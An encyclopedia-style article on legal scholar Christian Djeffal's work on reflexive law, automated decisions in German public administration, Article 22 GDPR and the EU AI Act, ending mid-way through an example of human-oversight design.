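# Christian Djeffal on reflexive AI law and AI in public administration

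## Djeffal's career and his idea of reflexive law

Christian Djeffal is a German legal scholar who studies how law and technology shape each other, with artificial intelligence (AI) as his main case. He is Professor of Law, Innovation and Legal Design at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Law's best-known task in this field is to limit what people may do with a machine. Djeffal accepts that task but holds that law can also push a technology towards public aims while engineers are still building it. He has applied this view to automated decisions by public authorities, European data protection law and governments' plans for AI. Descriptions of his research sometimes use the word "reflexive", which legal sociologists have used since the 1980s.

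He studied law at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich and at University College London, and took his doctorate in international law at Humboldt University of Berlin, at the chair of Georg Nolte. Cambridge University Press published the thesis in 2016 as *Static and Evolutive Treaty Interpretation: A Functional Reconstruction*. The title refers to the old question of whether judges should hold a treaty's words to the meaning they had when states agreed on them (static interpretation) or let the meaning develop with later circumstances (evolutive interpretation). The year of the doctorate is uncertain. His university profile, TUM's *Prof. Dr. Christian Djeffal*, doesn't give one, and a speaker's biography, 1E9's *Christian Djeffal*, gives 2016, which may be the book's publication date. He had research stays in Amsterdam in 2010 and in Cambridge and Heidelberg in 2012, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung,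 a German political foundation.

From 2016 to 2019 he worked at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, in a research area called "Global Constitutionalism and the Internet". According to the department page at TUM, he led this area; according to his university profile, he coordinated it under the jurist Ingolf Pernice and led a project on digital public administration. He joined TUM in July 2019 as Professor of Law, Science and Technology, and still had that title when he was interviewed for TUM IEAI's *Reflections on AI*. The professorship has since taken its present name. He also directs the Center for Responsible AI Technologies, which TUM runs with the Munich School of Philosophy and the University of Augsburg. In 2019 he joined the board of Germany's National E-Government Competence Center (NEGZ), where he now chairs the committee for research and projects.

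### Reflexive law in Teubner's sense

The term "reflexive law" comes from the German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner. In *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law*, written in 1983 amid political disputes over deregulation, he distinguished three ways in which law can work. Formal law marks out areas in which private people pursue their own interests, without aiming at a particular outcome. Substantive law, which grew with the welfare state, prescribes the desired outcome. Reflexive law is also a form of intervention, but without responsibility for the outcome. It sets who takes part in a decision, by what procedure and with what powers, and leaves the decision to the participants. Teubner called this "regulated autonomy".

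He illustrated the idea with contract law and saw collective bargaining as its clearest real case. Under command-and-control rules for factory pay, parliament sets the wage and inspectors fine any employer who pays less. Under pure self-regulation, the courts enforce whatever the employer and each worker sign, even if the worker has little bargaining power. Under reflexive law, a statute protects the workers' right to organise and sets out how the two sides must negotiate, but leaves the wage to them. The workers will probably get more than they would have alone. If one side later grows too strong, the legislature changes the bargaining rules rather than setting the wage. Reflexive law therefore steers indirectly, by making organisations examine and correct their own conduct, and legislators revise it as they gain experience.

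Teubner's first reason for preferring reflexive law came from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Modern society consists of specialised systems such as the economy, science and education, each with its own logic, and all of them are too complex for a single centre to control. Detailed statutes on schools or welfare therefore either fail or damage what they regulate. His second reason, from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, was that decisions gain legitimacy from fair procedures of discussion. Teubner called his result "merely hypothetical" and said it needed strong empirical testing. He also conceded that consumer protection was a shaky example, because rearranging procedures fails where one side keeps its advantage in power and information.

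Erhard Blankenburg argued in *The Poverty of Evolutionism* that reflexive law contradicts itself, because it promises legal restraint through procedure, while new procedures have historically brought more substantive rules with them instead of replacing them. Teubner's rejoinder, *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, treated the underlying theory of self-referring legal systems as a heuristic device for generating hypotheses. This position is more modest and much easier to defend than the claim that law is evolving in a reflexive direction.

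### Where Djeffal uses the word

Djeffal makes little use of the word "reflexive". The description of his research at TUM includes "a reflexive development of constitutional law in light of new technological affordances" (affordances are what a technology makes possible). The phrase seems to mean that constitutional lawyers should re-examine their own concepts when technology changes what states and companies can do. Teubner instead used the word for unions, firms and associations that examine themselves within a legal framework. The word also appears in the title of *Reflexive Prompt Engineering* (Djeffal, 2025), which is about responsible ways of instructing generative AI.

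*AI, Democracy and the Law* (Djeffal, 2019), where one would most expect to find the idea of reflexive law, sets out his general view of law and technology without using the word "reflexive" or mentioning Teubner. His German writings come closer to the idea. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, a report on AI in public administration, he recommends more experimentation clauses, which are statutory permissions to try something out under special rules, and wants the findings to inform later lawmaking. In *Normative Leitlinien für künstliche Intelligenz in Regierung und öffentlicher Verwaltung*, a chapter on guidelines for government, he describes AI as technologies still in the making, which law and official strategies steer.

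Reflexive law is a recurring theme in Djeffal's writing rather than a theory. Neither the 2019 chapter nor his work on sustainable AI defines the term or explains when indirect steering works better than a direct order.

Djeffal's approach still resembles Teubner's in some ways, most visibly in what Djeffal calls democratic rebalancing. He draws on two German court cases that have nothing to do with AI. In its Lisbon judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court allowed Germany to transfer powers to the European Union on condition that the national parliament gained effective influence over European politics. The constitutional court of Baden-Württemberg let a university president take over powers from the professors on condition that the president became accountable to them, which in practice meant an election. Both courts accepted a shift of power but required a new procedure to balance it.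 Djeffal wants lawyers to treat delegating decisions to AI systems in the same way, and to ask what would rebalance it before they call it undemocratic.

In Teubner's theory, law restrains itself out of regard for the logic of other systems. Djeffal's account gives law much less reason for this restraint, because he holds that statutes carry the authority of a democratic vote. Where technology itself governs behaviour, he argues, statutes must take precedence over the technology's functional requirements.

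### AI as an open technology

The main argument of *AI, Democracy and the Law* does not need the word "reflexive". It runs roughly as follows:

1. "AI" names a research question and a changing set of technologies, so no particular use follows from it.
2. The same technologies can serve opposite purposes.
3. Which purposes they serve depends on choices that people make in research, design, use and regulation.
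4. Where those choices affect human rights, a democratic legal order must be able to make or correct them.

From this he concludes that law should guide the development of AI towards public aims as well as limit the harm.

For the first premise, Djeffal goes back to the field's underlying question of whether systems can solve complex problems independently. Researchers have never agreed on whether these systems should match human intelligence or only act as if they were intelligent. They have used both hand-built decision trees and neural networks, with data sets ranging from small to enormous. They also disagree about whether machines should replace people (automation) or extend what people can do (augmentation).

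The second premise, which he repeats most, is that AI is a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for an invention that finds uses across the whole economy. In the magazine Kommune21 (2018) he compared it with iron, which people can make into swords or ploughshares. His best example is privacy. A network operator can use AI to profile someone who has disclosed nothing, from the activity of the people around them. But a chatbot could also learn a person's privacy preferences in a short conversation and apply them to every online service that person uses.

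He makes the same argument about elections, less convincingly. Campaigns have used personal profiles to target voters, and he imagines voters using the same technique to profile candidates and estimate which promises they will keep. His version is a thought experiment, while voter targeting has had well-funded buyers. His premise that technology is open would be stronger if it separated possible uses from likely ones. Still, the imbalance arguably helps his conclusion, because if the market produces harmful uses unprompted, beneficial ones may need some help from the law.

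The third premise rests on cases in which a seemingly technical matter involves a choice. Someone has to decide whether an algorithm that assigns children to schools should minimise the length of the journey, minimise its danger, or aim for a social mix in each school. People make other choices after the engineers have finished. When an employer uses a credit score to judge whether an applicant is reliable, the fault lies in using the score in a setting for which nobody designed it.

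The fourth premise supplies the normative argument for using law to steer AI. People's ability to steer AI does not show that the law should do it, since engineers, markets or professional ethics might guide it instead. Djeffal argues that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights allow restrictions of rights only on a legal basis, and he treats law as a stand-in for a democratic decision taken beforehand. The requirement depends on the effect on rights, whether or not a machine formally decides anything. Regulators who look only at automated decisions therefore miss recommendation systems, which can affect rights just as much. This is the strongest part of the chapter, although it applies most directly to public authorities and offers less guidance on private developers' obligations.

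Djeffal names three ways law can guide a technology. Law can limit it, as when data protection law bars developers from using certain training data. Law can also motivate development, as the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities does by obliging states to promote research into assistive technologies. And it can shape design, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does by requiring organisations to build data protection into a system from the planning stage. In his 2018 report, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, Djeffal had already used the term "law by design" for building legal requirements into technology.

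Timing is a difficulty for all three. Djeffal argued in Kommune21 that a positive influence matters most while a technology is young. But in *AI, Democracy and the Law* he observes that knowledge of a technology's consequences often comes too late, and recalls the scientists who worked with radiation before anyone understood its dangers. Lawmakers therefore have the most influence before they know what a technology will do. He responds with a principle he calls designability: developers should keep a system changeable, and make both the system and the choices behind it intelligible to everyone it affects. This is sensible, because a society can then see and correct mistakes it did not foresee. But he is too quick to conclude that machine learning is changeable by definition because it can adapt. A model's owner can retrain it, but the people who live with its results, whom his principle is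 meant to serve, usually cannot.

### Sustainable development as a frame for AI

Djeffal thinks the choice of vocabulary for debating a technology helps shape it. People discuss stem cells mainly in ethical terms and 5G networks mainly in political terms, though both raise ethical and political questions. He thought people working on AI policy had settled on ethics and human rights without much thought about the alternatives. In the Global Solutions Initiative's *Global Solutions Journal* (2019), he proposed sustainable development as an alternative, under the name "sustainable development of artificial intelligence", or SAID.

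Sustainable development is an attractive frame for AI because it already joins a goal to a limit. The UN's Brundtland Commission defined it in 1987 as development that meets present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Debates about AI similarly weigh what a system can do against privacy, transparency or autonomy. The frame also covers whole societies, whereas much discussion of AI fairness considers only single applications. It also has institutions behind it, since the UN's 2030 Agenda includes goals, indicators and a process in which governments, companies and civil society follow progress.

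SAID makes four recommendations to governments. They should find out where AI is in use and with what effects, and share the results. Djeffal was impatient with the attention given to whom driverless cars should hit in a crash, when AI was quietly becoming part of everyday infrastructure. Governments should also coordinate the national AI strategies that countries such as Canada, China, France and Germany had begun to publish. He called this a "strategy of strategies", in which countries would keep competing but stop repeating each other's inventions and mistakes. He returned to national AI strategies in 2022.

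The third request concerns justice. Djeffal asks who receives the wealth from trained neural networks when the people who supply the training data do not share in it. He also raises the case of gig workers in developing countries who label data without legal protection and may be making their own skills redundant. Finally, he wants governments to build the means of testing AI and create "agents of good design", modelled on the data protection officers who draw attention to data protection within their organisations. For decisions in a city, he suggests that a group of residents, chosen by lot and trained, act as a data ethics commission. These last proposals are close to reflexive law in Teubner's sense, since they change who takes part in decisions without prescribing the result.

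Djeffal's proposal for sustainable AI development borrows more from the structure of environmental policy than from its subject. He writes oddly little about the electricity and materials that AI consumes, and he remarks that sustainable AI development need not deal with environmental impacts.

### Can aims this broad bind anyone?

One objection to the concept of sustainability is that almost any policy can pass as sustainable. In *Sustainable AI Development (SAID)*, Djeffal (2020) concedes that the concept is vague and has no fixed core. He responds that states settle its content by deliberation and then write it down, as in the 2030 Agenda, which has 17 goals and 169 targets, with indicators to show progress. He considers the flexibility an advantage because new concerns, such as data protection, can be added later.

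This answers part of the objection. A target with an indicator is no longer vague, and a government that misses it can be asked to explain why. But the 2030 Agenda is a political commitment that no court enforces, and Djeffal says only that several of the concerns most relevant to AI "could" be added to it. Until they are, a state can report good progress on its targets while deploying AI however it likes. A framework with room for every consideration also provides no way to rank them when two conflict.

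One of Djeffal's own cases shows that the binding force comes from ordinary law. Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, used to have officials check mismatches between income records before it pursued a debt, in about 20,000 cases a year. It then automated the process and expected 783,000. The matching algorithm hardly changed, but officials no longer checked the mismatches, and the system spread people's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights even when they had earned the money in a few weeks. Some people received demands for debts they did not owe. Djeffal examines the technology, its social setting and its governance, and shows convincingly that most of the damage came from removing human checks and sending letters that people could not understand. His diagnosis is good, but it does not depend on the concept of sustainable development. In November 2019, the Federal Court of Australia declared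 one of these debts invalid under social security law, because averaged income did not prove that the person owed anything.

Reflexive aims fare somewhat better, because a procedural duty can be exact even when its purpose is broad. Anyone can check whether a company has appointed a data protection officer, even though nobody can say precisely when it respects privacy enough. But an organisation can follow the procedure and carry on as before, a weakness Teubner admitted for consumer law. Regulators then tend to add substantive rules, as Blankenburg predicted, which is awkward for reflexive law as a theory of legal restraint. This does little damage to Djeffal's argument, because he never promised less law and his argument already includes firmer norms: the need for a legal basis, human rights, and the proportionality test, with which courts weigh a measure's benefits against its harm to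 rights. A government can use SAID to identify what it should consider, but a claimant will need those norms when the government ignores it.

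## AI and automated decisions in public administration

In his work on public administration, Djeffal applies his general view of law and technology to detailed legal rules. A tax assessment or a speed limit binds the people it applies to, so the state needs legal authority for it whether an official or a computer produces it. This problem predates the current interest in AI. European cities installed traffic-signal systems in the 1950s, and lawyers soon began debating the legal nature of the signals' decisions (Henseler 2022).

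Djeffal's main text on the subject is *Artificial Intelligence and Public Governance* (2020), the English version of his chapter on guidelines for government. He again defines AI by its research question, which is how to build systems that can, in the philosopher Klaus Mainzer's words, "solve problems efficiently on their own". This definition is broad enough to cover both a motorway sign and a neural network. Its breadth suits administrative law, where who or what decides often matters more than how the software works, but it also means his guidelines have to stay general.

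Most of Djeffal's examples are German. On motorways, an automated system uses sensor data on traffic and weather to change the speed limits on the signs, and those limits are legally binding administrative acts. Tax offices use risk filters to choose whose receipts to check. Federal police tested face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station, and police in Mannheim tested cameras meant to recognise an assault or a theft. Djeffal contrasts these police cameras with cameras that look for free parking spaces, which can blur faces and number plates in real time, to make his usual point that the effect on privacy depends on what people choose to build.

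Djeffal treats AI in government as a design task. Governments have unusual influence over the result, since they use the technology, pay for research into it and regulate it. He thinks supervision after the event can only find and repair faults, whereas the important choices come earlier. Because nobody can predict the effects of a technology or a guideline, he wants governments to keep renewing their guidelines, which is close to reflexive law.

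### Five kinds of guideline

Djeffal distinguishes guidelines that come from law, technology, organisation, strategies and visions. For law's three functions of motivating, limiting and shaping technology, he gives these legal sources, as they stood when he wrote:

| Function | Legal source | Consequence for AI in government |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Article 41, EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | The right to impartial, fair and timely treatment could require AI where it does the job much better |
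| Motivation | Article 4(1)(g), UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | States must promote assistive technologies |
| Motivation | Act on the Federal Office for Information Security | Without a specific reason, the Office may analyse federal data traffic only by machine; staff may look once the system finds an anomaly |
| Limitation | Section 114(4), Federal Civil Servants Act | Automated processing of personal data may not be the only basis for a decision about a civil servant |
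| Limitation | Article 11(1), Bavarian E-Government Act | Authorities may use AI only if they can secure it |
| Design | Section 71, Federal Data Protection Act | Police and prosecutors must build data protection into their systems |

Technology shapes later technology because engineers reuse program libraries and training data, along with the choices built into them. Some organisational measures are required by law, such as the data protection officers that many bodies must appoint under Article 37 GDPR and section 38 of the Federal Data Protection Act. Strategies, such as Berlin's plan for a "smart city", set out aims and the means of reaching them. A vision (*Leitbild*) is a concept that frames how people see an issue. Djeffal's candidates include Article 12(1) of Bremen's constitution, which places human beings above technology and machines. The provision was written after the Second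 World War with industrialisation in mind, and no court had applied it by 2020.

The list is useful because it shows officials how many decisions about AI they make before any AI statute applies, but a citizen can't sue over a strategy or a vision. Djeffal's boldest legal suggestion, that Article 41 might create a "right to AI", is also weaker in Germany than it seems, because the article covers EU institutions and agencies, not German authorities such as town halls. A general principle of good administration binds those authorities at most when they apply EU law.

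### Section 35a and the tax return

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 1 January 2017, governs automated administrative acts, which are binding decisions that a public authority issues in individual cases without a human official deciding them. It allows them only if a statute or statutory ordinance permits the automation and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. An authority has discretion when parliament lets it decide whether to act and by what means. A margin of appreciation is an expert body's power to judge whether a legal requirement is met, as when superiors assess a civil servant's performance.

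Parliament wrote this section while reforming tax procedure, and the parallel tax rules best illustrate how an automated act works. Under section 155(4) of the Tax Code, a tax office may issue a fully automated assessment if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Suppose an employee declares a salary that matches her employer's report and claims €600 in travel costs. The risk filter finds nothing unusual, the program calculates the tax, and she receives a binding assessment that no official has seen.

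The next year she claims €9,000 for a home office. The filter flags the return, and an official asks for receipts, decides how much of the claim the law allows and issues the assessment. She could also have brought in an official herself by writing an explanation in the field the tax form provides for this. The Tax Code also requires officials to examine a random sample of returns, so even an ordinary return may reach a human. In both years she can lodge an objection within a month.

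The statute fixes the amount of tax, so the tax office has no discretion over it. The filter only determines whether an official examines the case. The general rule in section 35a allows automation only where another law permits it, whereas the Tax Code itself permits automation unless a case needs human attention.

Djeffal sees a humane purpose in this arrangement. In *The Internet of Things and Public Administration* (2017), the English version of an article for German administrative lawyers, he calls it "process humanization by automation". The Federal Court of Auditors had found in 2006 that tax offices could no longer guarantee uniform enforcement. The reform's drafters wanted staff to concentrate on the cases that needed them, and Djeffal infers that automation can lead to more meaningful human contact, not less. (The article grew out of a project on connected devices in government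 that Cisco, which sells network equipment, sponsored, according to HIIG's *Internet of Things Entrepreneurship eGovernment*.)

The inference is plausible for overloaded tax offices, but section 155(4) does not oblige a finance ministry to keep the staff time it saves. Djeffal accepts that the technology does not achieve the humane purpose by itself and that governments have to pursue it. He gives the Australian debt scheme as an example of the opposite, because the agency passed telephone calls to a private call centre.

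German practice has since moved further in the direction of the tax reform. In May 2025, North Rhine-Westphalia began testing an AI module in four tax offices to separate simple income-tax returns from those an official needs to handle. That July, the tax office in Kassel began sending some taxpayers a proposed assessment based on data it already held. Both projects simplify easy cases, but supporting Djeffal's claim would require evidence that difficult cases now get more attention.

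### May a machine exercise discretion?

The motorway signs already conflict with a literal reading of section 35a, because automated systems set enforceable speed limits every day under road traffic regulations that give authorities discretion over those limits. In 2017 Djeffal considered two readings of the section. On an abstract reading, full automation is unlawful whenever the underlying statute grants discretion. He prefers a concrete reading, which allows full automation if no discretion remains in the individual case because the authority already exercised it when it set up the system.

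Djeffal has some good arguments for allowing automated discretion. Officials often exercise discretion by following standard guidelines, partly so that similar cases are treated alike. The parallel provision in social law does not ban automated discretion. The Federal Administrative Court has also treated an algorithm-based traffic system as a lasting administrative act without objecting to the automation. But Djeffal concedes that the legislature stressed the need for a human decision.

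The concrete reading is too permissive. Any authority that installs decision software has settled in advance how it will decide, so the exclusion of discretion would exclude almost nothing. Djeffal proposes removing unusual cases from the automatic process through technical measures or at the citizen's request. That is sensible policy, but section 35a doesn't provide for it.

By 2020 Djeffal relied less on this reading. He reported a simpler solution, in which a specific statute that permits automated discretion overrides the general rule, and called it pragmatic but untested in court. He also argued that permitting or forbidding automation is not enough, because authorities need guidance on how to protect people when a system exercises discretion. He thought it hardly conceivable that machines could take over decisions with a margin of appreciation. Language models now write passable staff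 appraisals, so the technical part of his doubt is outdated, but the legal part still holds because the law entrusts the judgement to a particular body.

Djeffal takes a more promising approach in his 2018 study for the National E-Government Competence Center, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*. He wants the legislature to write design principles into section 35a and to regulate systems that merely assist officials. Experimentation clauses could eventually replace the section. He proposes judging a system by a "socio-technical comparison" of people's rights and interests before and after its introduction, usually based on a trial and measured against the constitution. This has the merit of also counting the faults of the old procedure, such as a tax office's slowness and inconsistency.

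### State laws on digital government

Germany's e-government laws dealt with matters such as IT security, but Djeffal observed in 2017 that they did not mention the internet of things, meaning networked objects that sense their surroundings and react. Five years later two states had gone further, and he compares them in his chapter for Kohtamäki and Peuker's *Die Digitalisierung der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2023).

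Schleswig-Holstein's IT Deployment Act of 2022 covers "data-driven" technologies and sorts them by degree of automation into assistance, delegation and autonomous decisions. It bans several uses, including mass biometric identification at public assemblies and issuing administrative acts that involve discretion. Other uses must meet requirements on transparency, human oversight, data, risk management and IT security. Djeffal objects that not all AI is data-driven, and that risk depends on where and how an authority uses a system as well as on its degree of automation. For example, an assistance system in child protection can do more harm than a system that issues parking permits fully automatically.

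Bavaria's Digital Act, also from 2022, requires authorities to check fully automated procedures regularly for suitability, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to secure AI through "suitable" control and legal protection. Djeffal calls this more cautious and design-oriented, and likes that it can accommodate new standards without being amended. That makes it more durable, but Bavarian citizens have much less idea of what the authority owes them.

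In the same chapter, he describes rule-based systems, in which programmers write out each condition, as a form of AI that people now regard as outdated. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Generative KI für die Verwaltung?* (2025), by contrast, argues that much simpler solutions exist for many proposed uses of generative AI, and recommends that authorities store official information as data instead of in documents and consider rule-based approaches. This is the better advice for automated administrative acts, because where the law leaves no discretion, programmers can often write its conditions as rules that a court can check.

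### Article 22 GDPR: prohibition or right?

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to companies as well as authorities. Its four paragraphs provide, in substance:

1. Everyone has a right to be spared decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these change their legal position or affect them about as seriously. Profiling counts as automated processing.
2. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.
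3. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the organisation itself must take suitable measures to protect the person's "rights and freedoms and legitimate interests". At a minimum, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.
4. These decisions may not use especially sensitive data, such as health data, unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, again with suitable safeguards.

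The automatic tax assessment relies on the exception for decisions that national law authorises.

Lawyers long disagreed about the word "right" in Article 22(1) of the GDPR. Regulating for Globalization's *The New Normal Data Protection in the Era of Automation* (2020) explained that it could mean an opt-out that people must invoke, or a general prohibition that protects them without any action. An opt-out would let a bank reject loan applications by machine until somebody objected, whereas a prohibition would require the bank to have an exception before it starts. Thomas Helbing's practitioner commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, reads the article as a prohibition.

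*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (2020) sets out the dispute over whether the rule applies only when individuals invoke it. Djeffal does not formally take a side, but he warns that if it does, organisations may break the rule and hope that nobody complains. His own theory also requires more than an opt-out, because a duty about how to build a system must apply before anyone complains.

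### Article 22 as a design rule

That article starts with history. France passed the first such rule in 1978, after a scandal over a plan to link government files on citizens. It banned fully automated decisions that assessed human behaviour, whether by public or private bodies, although such systems were still largely a future prospect. The EU's 1995 data protection directive kept the basic rule but added exceptions, provided that safeguards protected the person's legitimate interests. The GDPR extended those safeguards to the person's "rights and freedoms". Djeffal concludes that a flat ban had become a rule for separating acceptable from unacceptable automation.

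He then points out that the phrase "rights and freedoms and legitimate interests" is not limited to data protection and that the list of minimum safeguards is open-ended. The word "measures" also appears in Article 25 GDPR, which everyone accepts as a duty to build data protection into technology. Finally, he argues that no list drawn up in advance can protect people effectively in every case, because how a system affects someone's rights often depends on its particular technical and social design. He concludes that Article 22 itself imposes a law-by-design duty. On this reading, an organisation developing a system must assess its good and bad effects and weigh the possible safeguards during development, and for novel AI the usual data protection impact assessment may not be enough. He restated the thesis in German in *Art. 22 DSGVO als sozio-technische Gestaltungsnorm*.

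Djeffal uses transparency as his test case. If a tax office explained its risk filter to everyone, evaders could learn to get past it, so German law allows the office to keep it secret. He argues for choosing the measure that protects people best, which may sometimes be independent oversight rather than an explanation.

The reading fits the text well, but it has one difficulty that matters most for government. When an authority relies on a national law, paragraph 2 requires that law to contain the safeguards. The design duty therefore falls first on parliament, and reaches the authority and its engineers only as far as parliament passes it on. Replacing lists of safeguards with a duty to balance all interests also has a drawback, because it leaves much to the organisation doing the balancing and gives people something less definite to ask for than a human review.

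### The Court of Justice and the proposed amendment

The EU Court of Justice settled the older dispute in December 2023, in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the individual does not invoke it.

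Both holdings favour the broad reading that Djeffal's theory depends on. A less noticed passage partly supports his design thesis. The Court said that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide for appropriate statistical methods, measures to reduce errors and protection against discrimination, which are requirements about how to build a system. But the Court took them from the GDPR's preamble and listed them as a minimum, alongside the right to human intervention, whereas Djeffal had argued against fixing the content in advance.

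The February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) is harder to reconcile with Djeffal's view of explanation as one safeguard among several. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. It relied on the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, which it linked to the right to contest a decision under Article 22. People can therefore generally claim an explanation. Djeffal's approach still holds where secrecy is at stake. A company that pleads trade secrets must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case. The GDPR also lets legislatures restrict access rights for tax purposes, so his secret risk filter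 may still be lawful if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its "Digital Omnibus" package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would drop the phrase about a right and instead state when organisations may take solely automated decisions. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change. It would continue the movement from ban to conditional permission that Djeffal traced from 1978, and would keep the paragraph on safeguards, the text he mainly relies on. Those safeguards would matter more because companies could use the contract exception more easily.

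### Human review as a formality

All of this applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an official approves a computer's recommendation without really considering it, the authority can argue that a human decided and that Article 22 does not apply. If that argument succeeds, the prohibition, the safeguards and Djeffal's design duty all cease to apply. His theory adds to what Article 22 requires, but does not extend it to more decisions.

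That range is small in practice. A government answer to parliament, which Djeffal analyses in the Kohtamäki and Peuker volume, listed 78 AI applications in the federal administration. Only about 10% aimed at full automation, and most of the rest assisted officials. *When Is a Decision Automated?*, an article on migration and asylum, argues that the legal categories miss these assistive systems. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, makes the same criticism and adds that the GDPR offers little protection against harm to groups. Djeffal addresses group harm by arguing that the open wording can include collective rights when a decision affects members of the group.

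Djeffal is less decisive about nominal review. He reports that some commentators would treat a decision as automated unless the human has the competence to judge it and a real influence on the result, while others hold that the human remains solely accountable. He describes the choice as one about extending responsibility but does not take a side. The legislative history he recounts shows why the choice is difficult. The European Commission warned in 1992 that officials might give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result. In 2014 the European Parliament wanted to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text left out "predominantly", so it is hard to argue that the legislature simply overlooked assisted decisions.

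*SCHUFA* narrows the gap, because its test is how strongly the final decision-maker relies on the machine. But the case concerned a score that one company passed to another, so courts would have to extend the reasoning to an official and a system within the same authority. They would also need evidence of that reliance. They could start with how often officials depart from recommendations and how long they spend on each case, although a low rate of disagreement might just mean that the system is good.

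Djeffal's best reply comes from his work on administrative law. He wrote in 2017 that a human decision is better only if the person making it has enough time and professional resources, and in a 2018 study he called on the legislature to regulate decision support in its own right. Schleswig-Holstein has partly done so with a law that covers assistance systems. The law also gives people a special complaint that leads to a human decision, but only against delegated and autonomous systems, so someone who suspects that an official merely approved the computer's suggestion cannot use it.

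## The EU AI Act and legal requirements built into AI systems

The EU AI Act covers many systems that only assist an official, which Article 22 GDPR mostly does not cover. It sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 bans a few, such as some forms of social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). High-risk uses, including hiring, grading students and assessing benefit claims, are lawful if the system's provider and the organisation deploying it meet detailed duties. The Act also requires disclosure for chatbots and AI-generated content, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The transparency rules followed on 2 August 2026, according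 to JSS's *AI Act* (2026). Most high-risk duties were due to start the same day, but on 16 June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a delay, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The Commission had proposed to start them by 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and by 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

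### Djeffal's comments on the draft

Djeffal has published little about the Act, and his clearest statements date from 2023, when it was still a draft. In an interview for Meinungsbarometer.info's *Wie gut kann die EU KI regulieren?* (2023), he supported sorting AI by risk because he thought the alternatives were worse. He objected that the draft simply listed high-risk uses, and he wanted abstract criteria as well. The final Act has some, but they serve more to exempt systems than to include them. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. An unlisted dangerous use generally stays outside the high-risk rules until the Commission adds it.

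Djeffal firmly supported prohibitions in principle but was cautious about particular ones. He said AI can already do so much that its use needs red lines. But he regarded a ban as the last resort, justified only where nobody could expect a legitimate use, and even for social scoring he wanted lawmakers to define the situations concerned. He also predicted that technical change would overtake Article 5 sooner than any other article. That prediction looks good so far, since the EU's 2026 amendments include new bans aimed at sexual deepfakes, as Wery (2026) reports in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*.

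Djeffal thought technical prescriptions tied to a specific technology would go too far. In his view, the draft's strength was that it regulated processes and so enabled people to take responsibility for what they develop. He accepted that compliance is a burden for start-ups, but pointed out that clear duties also limit their liability and may open fields that would otherwise be too risky.

His main criticism was the lack of public participation in risk management. He called it a mistake to believe that companies, their compliance departments and inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could fully grasp a new system's importance for society on their own. Article 9 of the final Act, which covers risk management, still does not require providers to consult the people affected.

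Generative AI reached the market during the negotiations over the Act. In *The EU AI Act at a crossroads* (2023), a post on the European Law Blog, Djeffal observed that the Commission, the Council and the Parliament agreed on much of the Act but disagreed about generative models. The eventual chapter on general-purpose models fits awkwardly with his objection to technology-specific rules, because it sets duties for a kind of model regardless of how people use it. But most of those duties concern documentation, testing and reporting, the kind of process-based regulation he had praised.

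### Law by design

Law by design means building legal requirements into a technology during its development. It is broader than privacy by design, which applies the same method only to data protection. It is also broader than automatic enforcement by software, such as a system that prevents a driver from exceeding the speed limit even on the way to hospital. Law by design can include such barriers, but it can also preserve a choice, for example by giving an official the time and information to reject a computer's output.

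Djeffal has tried to turn the idea into a method that engineers can use. According to TUM, he led a federally funded research project on law as a "design resource" from 2021 to 2024. Its goal was to develop advice for technology projects on keeping a design lawful and on using the design to advance legal, ethical and social goals. Another project examined how the legal duties of public-service media could become requirements and quality checks for their software.

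The Act's duty of human oversight shows what this translation involves. Suppose a company sells benefits offices a system that recommends whether to grant a claim, which is a high-risk use:

1. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to override its output and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.
2. European standards bodies work out the technical detail. If the provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.
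3. The provider turns the duty into a requirement that engineers can test, such as "the official forms a view before seeing the recommendation".
4. The engineers build a screen that hides the recommendation until the official has entered a provisional decision and a reason. Rejecting the recommendation takes no more clicks than accepting it.
5. In a trial, the provider plants wrong recommendations among real-looking cases and counts how many the officials catch.
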